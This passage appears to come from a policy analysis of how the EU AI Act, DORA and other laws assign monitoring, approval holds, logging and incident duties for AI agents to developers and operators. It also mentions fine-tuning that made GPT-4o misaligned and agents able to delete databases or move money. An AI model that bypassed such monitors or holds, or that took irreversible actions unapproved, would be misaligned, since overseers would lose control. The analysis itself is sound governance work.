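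A duty to hold actions until someone approves them is harder to find in the Act. A stop button ends a session, but it doesn't make each payment wait for approval. The Act's one explicit rule of this kind bars a deployer from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The Act has no similar rule for other actions that are hard to reverse, although legislators could have written one.

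The provider's instructions can fill this gap. If the provider instructs deployers to hold every rejection until a trained person approves it, Article 26 makes that a legal duty. The provider therefore has a lot of influence over how strict the duty is. Strict instructions could deter customers, but they would also help the provider blame a customer that ignored them. Vague instructions would leave deployers unsure what they must do, much as the developers' contracts do.

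The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. The Commission could state in them that monitoring an agent includes holding irreversible actions. That would influence national authorities, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Which agents count as high-risk, and from when

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU postponed both dates because technical standards and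 national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant design change, most agents will lose the exemption within months. If it doesn't, an operator could replace the model repeatedly and remain exempt.

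The invoice agent doesn't fit any of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and neither does an ordinary coding agent, even one that could delete a company's main database. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in the Act's lowest risk tier. The high-risk list is based mainly on what a system is for, but the need for a control protocol depends on what an agent can do. A program that only ranks CVs is probably high-risk, while an agent with access to the company's bank account may not be.

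An office agent can become high-risk if its work changes. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists task allocation and performance assessment as typical high-risk uses, so a coding agent that also assigned work to engineers and rated them could qualify. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision (quoted in Skadden's *AI Act Update*, 2026). But an employer can't avoid the rules just by having a manager approve the agent's choices. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

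*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could greatly widen the Act's reach. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

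Since the classification attaches to the system, the invoice company might then have Article 26 duties because its supplier also advertises the agent for recruitment. The Commission probably does not want every bookkeeper who uses a general-purpose agent to keep logs for six months. Developers would probably avoid this result by excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, from contracts to sales brochures.

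An operator that rents a hosted runtime still has its duties. The Commission's separate guidelines on transparency, which Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) summarises, define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. Taking that responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control". If the invoice company hired an accountancy firm that chose to use an agent, the firm would probably be the deployer. People who use agents for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, so any legal protection for consumers has to come from duties on somebody else.

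### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of the model, of a high-risk system built on it, or of both. The law uses different tests for the two roles.

For the model, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI use computing power as an indicator. A customer becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of old emails would take about 6 × 10¹⁸. The customer would have to do about 550,000 times as much training to become the model's provider.

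Few customers will come close to the limit, but it is based on how much computing a customer uses rather than how much the model's behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned on unrelated subjects would also fall far below it.

The test for high-risk systems, in Article 25, is much easier to meet. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A bank that fine-tuned a credit-scoring agent might therefore become the system's provider even if its fine-tuning fell far below the model threshold. A company that builds its own high-risk agent on a rented model is a provider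 from the start, because the Act also covers systems that companies build for their own use.

Suppose the invoice company asks its office agent to screen job applicants. If the agent was not previously high-risk, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company then has to manage the system's risks, document how the system works and assess whether it complies with the Act, in addition to its duties as a deployer.

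The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), normally requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine companies that don't comply. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

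Together with the draft guidelines, this gives developers two reasons to exclude high-risk uses. They avoid the provider's duties, and they don't have to help a customer that ignores the exclusion. That customer may then have to assess an agent whose failure modes only the developer knows. Another part of Article 25 requires suppliers of models for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide, but it isn't clear how this applies when the supplier has prohibited the use. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25.

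Different authorities may supervise the two companies. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises it as the provider, but national authorities still supervise its customers. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency has the central role, and the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services. If an agent used in recruitment failed, the AI Office might have the developer's records while the Federal Network Agency had the employer's logs, and the two authorities would have to combine this evidence to find out what happened.

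### Rules outside the AI Act

Banks already face stricter rules in some respects. Article 26 treats a financial institution as meeting its monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in EU financial law. A bank must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers the bank's IT whether or not an agent is high-risk. DORA requires financial firms to detect unusual activity promptly and set thresholds for alerts. A bank must normally send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

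If the leak was a major incident and the bank became aware of it when its engineer noticed the traffic at 23:30 on Friday, the first report would be due by 23:30 on Saturday. The purchasing team did not read the alert until Monday. DORA also requires contracts with technology suppliers to include help during incidents, which gives a bank a strong argument for demanding a contact at the developer. But DORA doesn't apply to the invoice company, because it is not a financial firm.

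South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare, must manage its risks, have people supervise it and keep records of these measures. The Act mainly covers companies that offer AI products or services, so a firm that uses an agent only for its own bookkeeping probably has no such duties. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

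Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, would have required companies that use AI for important decisions about people to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. It mainly targeted discrimination, so it did not address failures such as an agent deleting files. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then considered a narrower replacement, so operators need to check the current text before planning around these duties.

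| Regime | Logs | Live monitoring | Holding of actions | Human review | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Six months, if the deployer controls them | Monitoring required, but not explicitly live | Only for biometric matches, or if the instructions require it | Trained overseers, but not for each action | Serious incidents, immediately |
| DORA, financial firms | Yes, for IT systems | Prompt detection of unusual activity | No general rule | No rule for each action | Major incidents, normally within 24 hours |
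| South Korea, high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures, not a record of each action | Not explicitly | No | Human supervision | No general duty on operators |
| Colorado, as enacted in 2024 | Records of assessments, not of each action | No; yearly review | No | On appeal, if feasible | Discrimination, within 90 days |

None of these laws has a general rule that an agent must wait before doing something irreversible. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't add one, since they apply to the developers of the most capable models and not to the companies that use them.

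### Binding operators or developers

Operators know things about their own deployments that developers can't. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. A law that bound only developers would leave nobody legally responsible for dealing with those risks.

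But checking thousands of operators is much harder than checking a few developers. Suppose an inspection takes ten working days, so that one inspector can complete 20 a year. Inspecting 5,000 operators annually would take 250 inspectors, while spending 100 days a year on each of ten developers would take only five. With 50 inspectors for the operators, each operator would be inspected once every five years. An operator that changed its configuration four times a month would make 240 changes between inspections.

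The Commission already supervises developers. It has been able to fine the providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, about safety incidents. It could not question all of their customers in the same way.

A law aimed at operators also makes it easy to comply by producing documents without making the monitoring work. Article 26 doesn't require planted attacks or set a maximum miss rate, so a company could comply without testing its monitor, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models is more specific about a developer's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers of models that pose systemic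 risks must say who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks those risks, and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Developers could also comply only on paper, but the AI Office would have far fewer documents to check.

Fines may not persuade a small firm to do more. Suppose monitoring costs it €20,000 a year, it has a one-in-five chance of an inspection, and inspectors notice a missing monitor half the time. Monitoring would cost less than the expected fine only if the fine exceeded €200,000. For breaches of Article 26, the Act limits a small firm's fine to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000. That fine alone wouldn't make monitoring worthwhile, though the firm might still monitor its agents to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

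Small firms also bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. Live human monitoring around the clock takes more than four full-time people per post, so a two-person company could not provide it. The Omnibus simplifies paperwork for small providers but leaves Article 26 unchanged. Colorado's 2024 law would have excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and assessments, provided, among other things, that they did not train the system on their own data. That condition makes sense because fine-tuning can invalidate the developer's tests, but a small firm's agent can cause a lot of damage without it.

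The argument for binding developers is that they control the product. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that American software companies have sometimes left users to manage risks they could not control in practice, and that developers can handle some risks more reliably than each customer can separately. A law could require developers to supply agents that hold dangerous actions by default. A two-person firm would then get the safeguard without designing it. However, strict rules for developers could drive some customers to open-weight models.

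A better law would divide the duties between developers and operators and base them on what an agent can do. Developers would have to supply a working monitor and a way to hold actions, both on by default. Operators whose agents can move money, delete important records or disclose personal data would have to keep both on, decide which actions need approval and make sure somebody responds. The law would cover the invoice agent but not a program that only sorts photographs. A small firm with nobody on duty overnight could comply by setting the scaffold to refuse dangerous actions during those hours.

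Regulators could also use developers' records to choose which operators to inspect. If 400 of the 5,000 operators had switched off the hold, the 50 inspectors could visit all of them within five months. Developers would need to disclose only the setting, not the customer's data. Operators that run open-weight models would not appear in those records, so inspectors would have to find them in other ways, such as random visits and incident reports.
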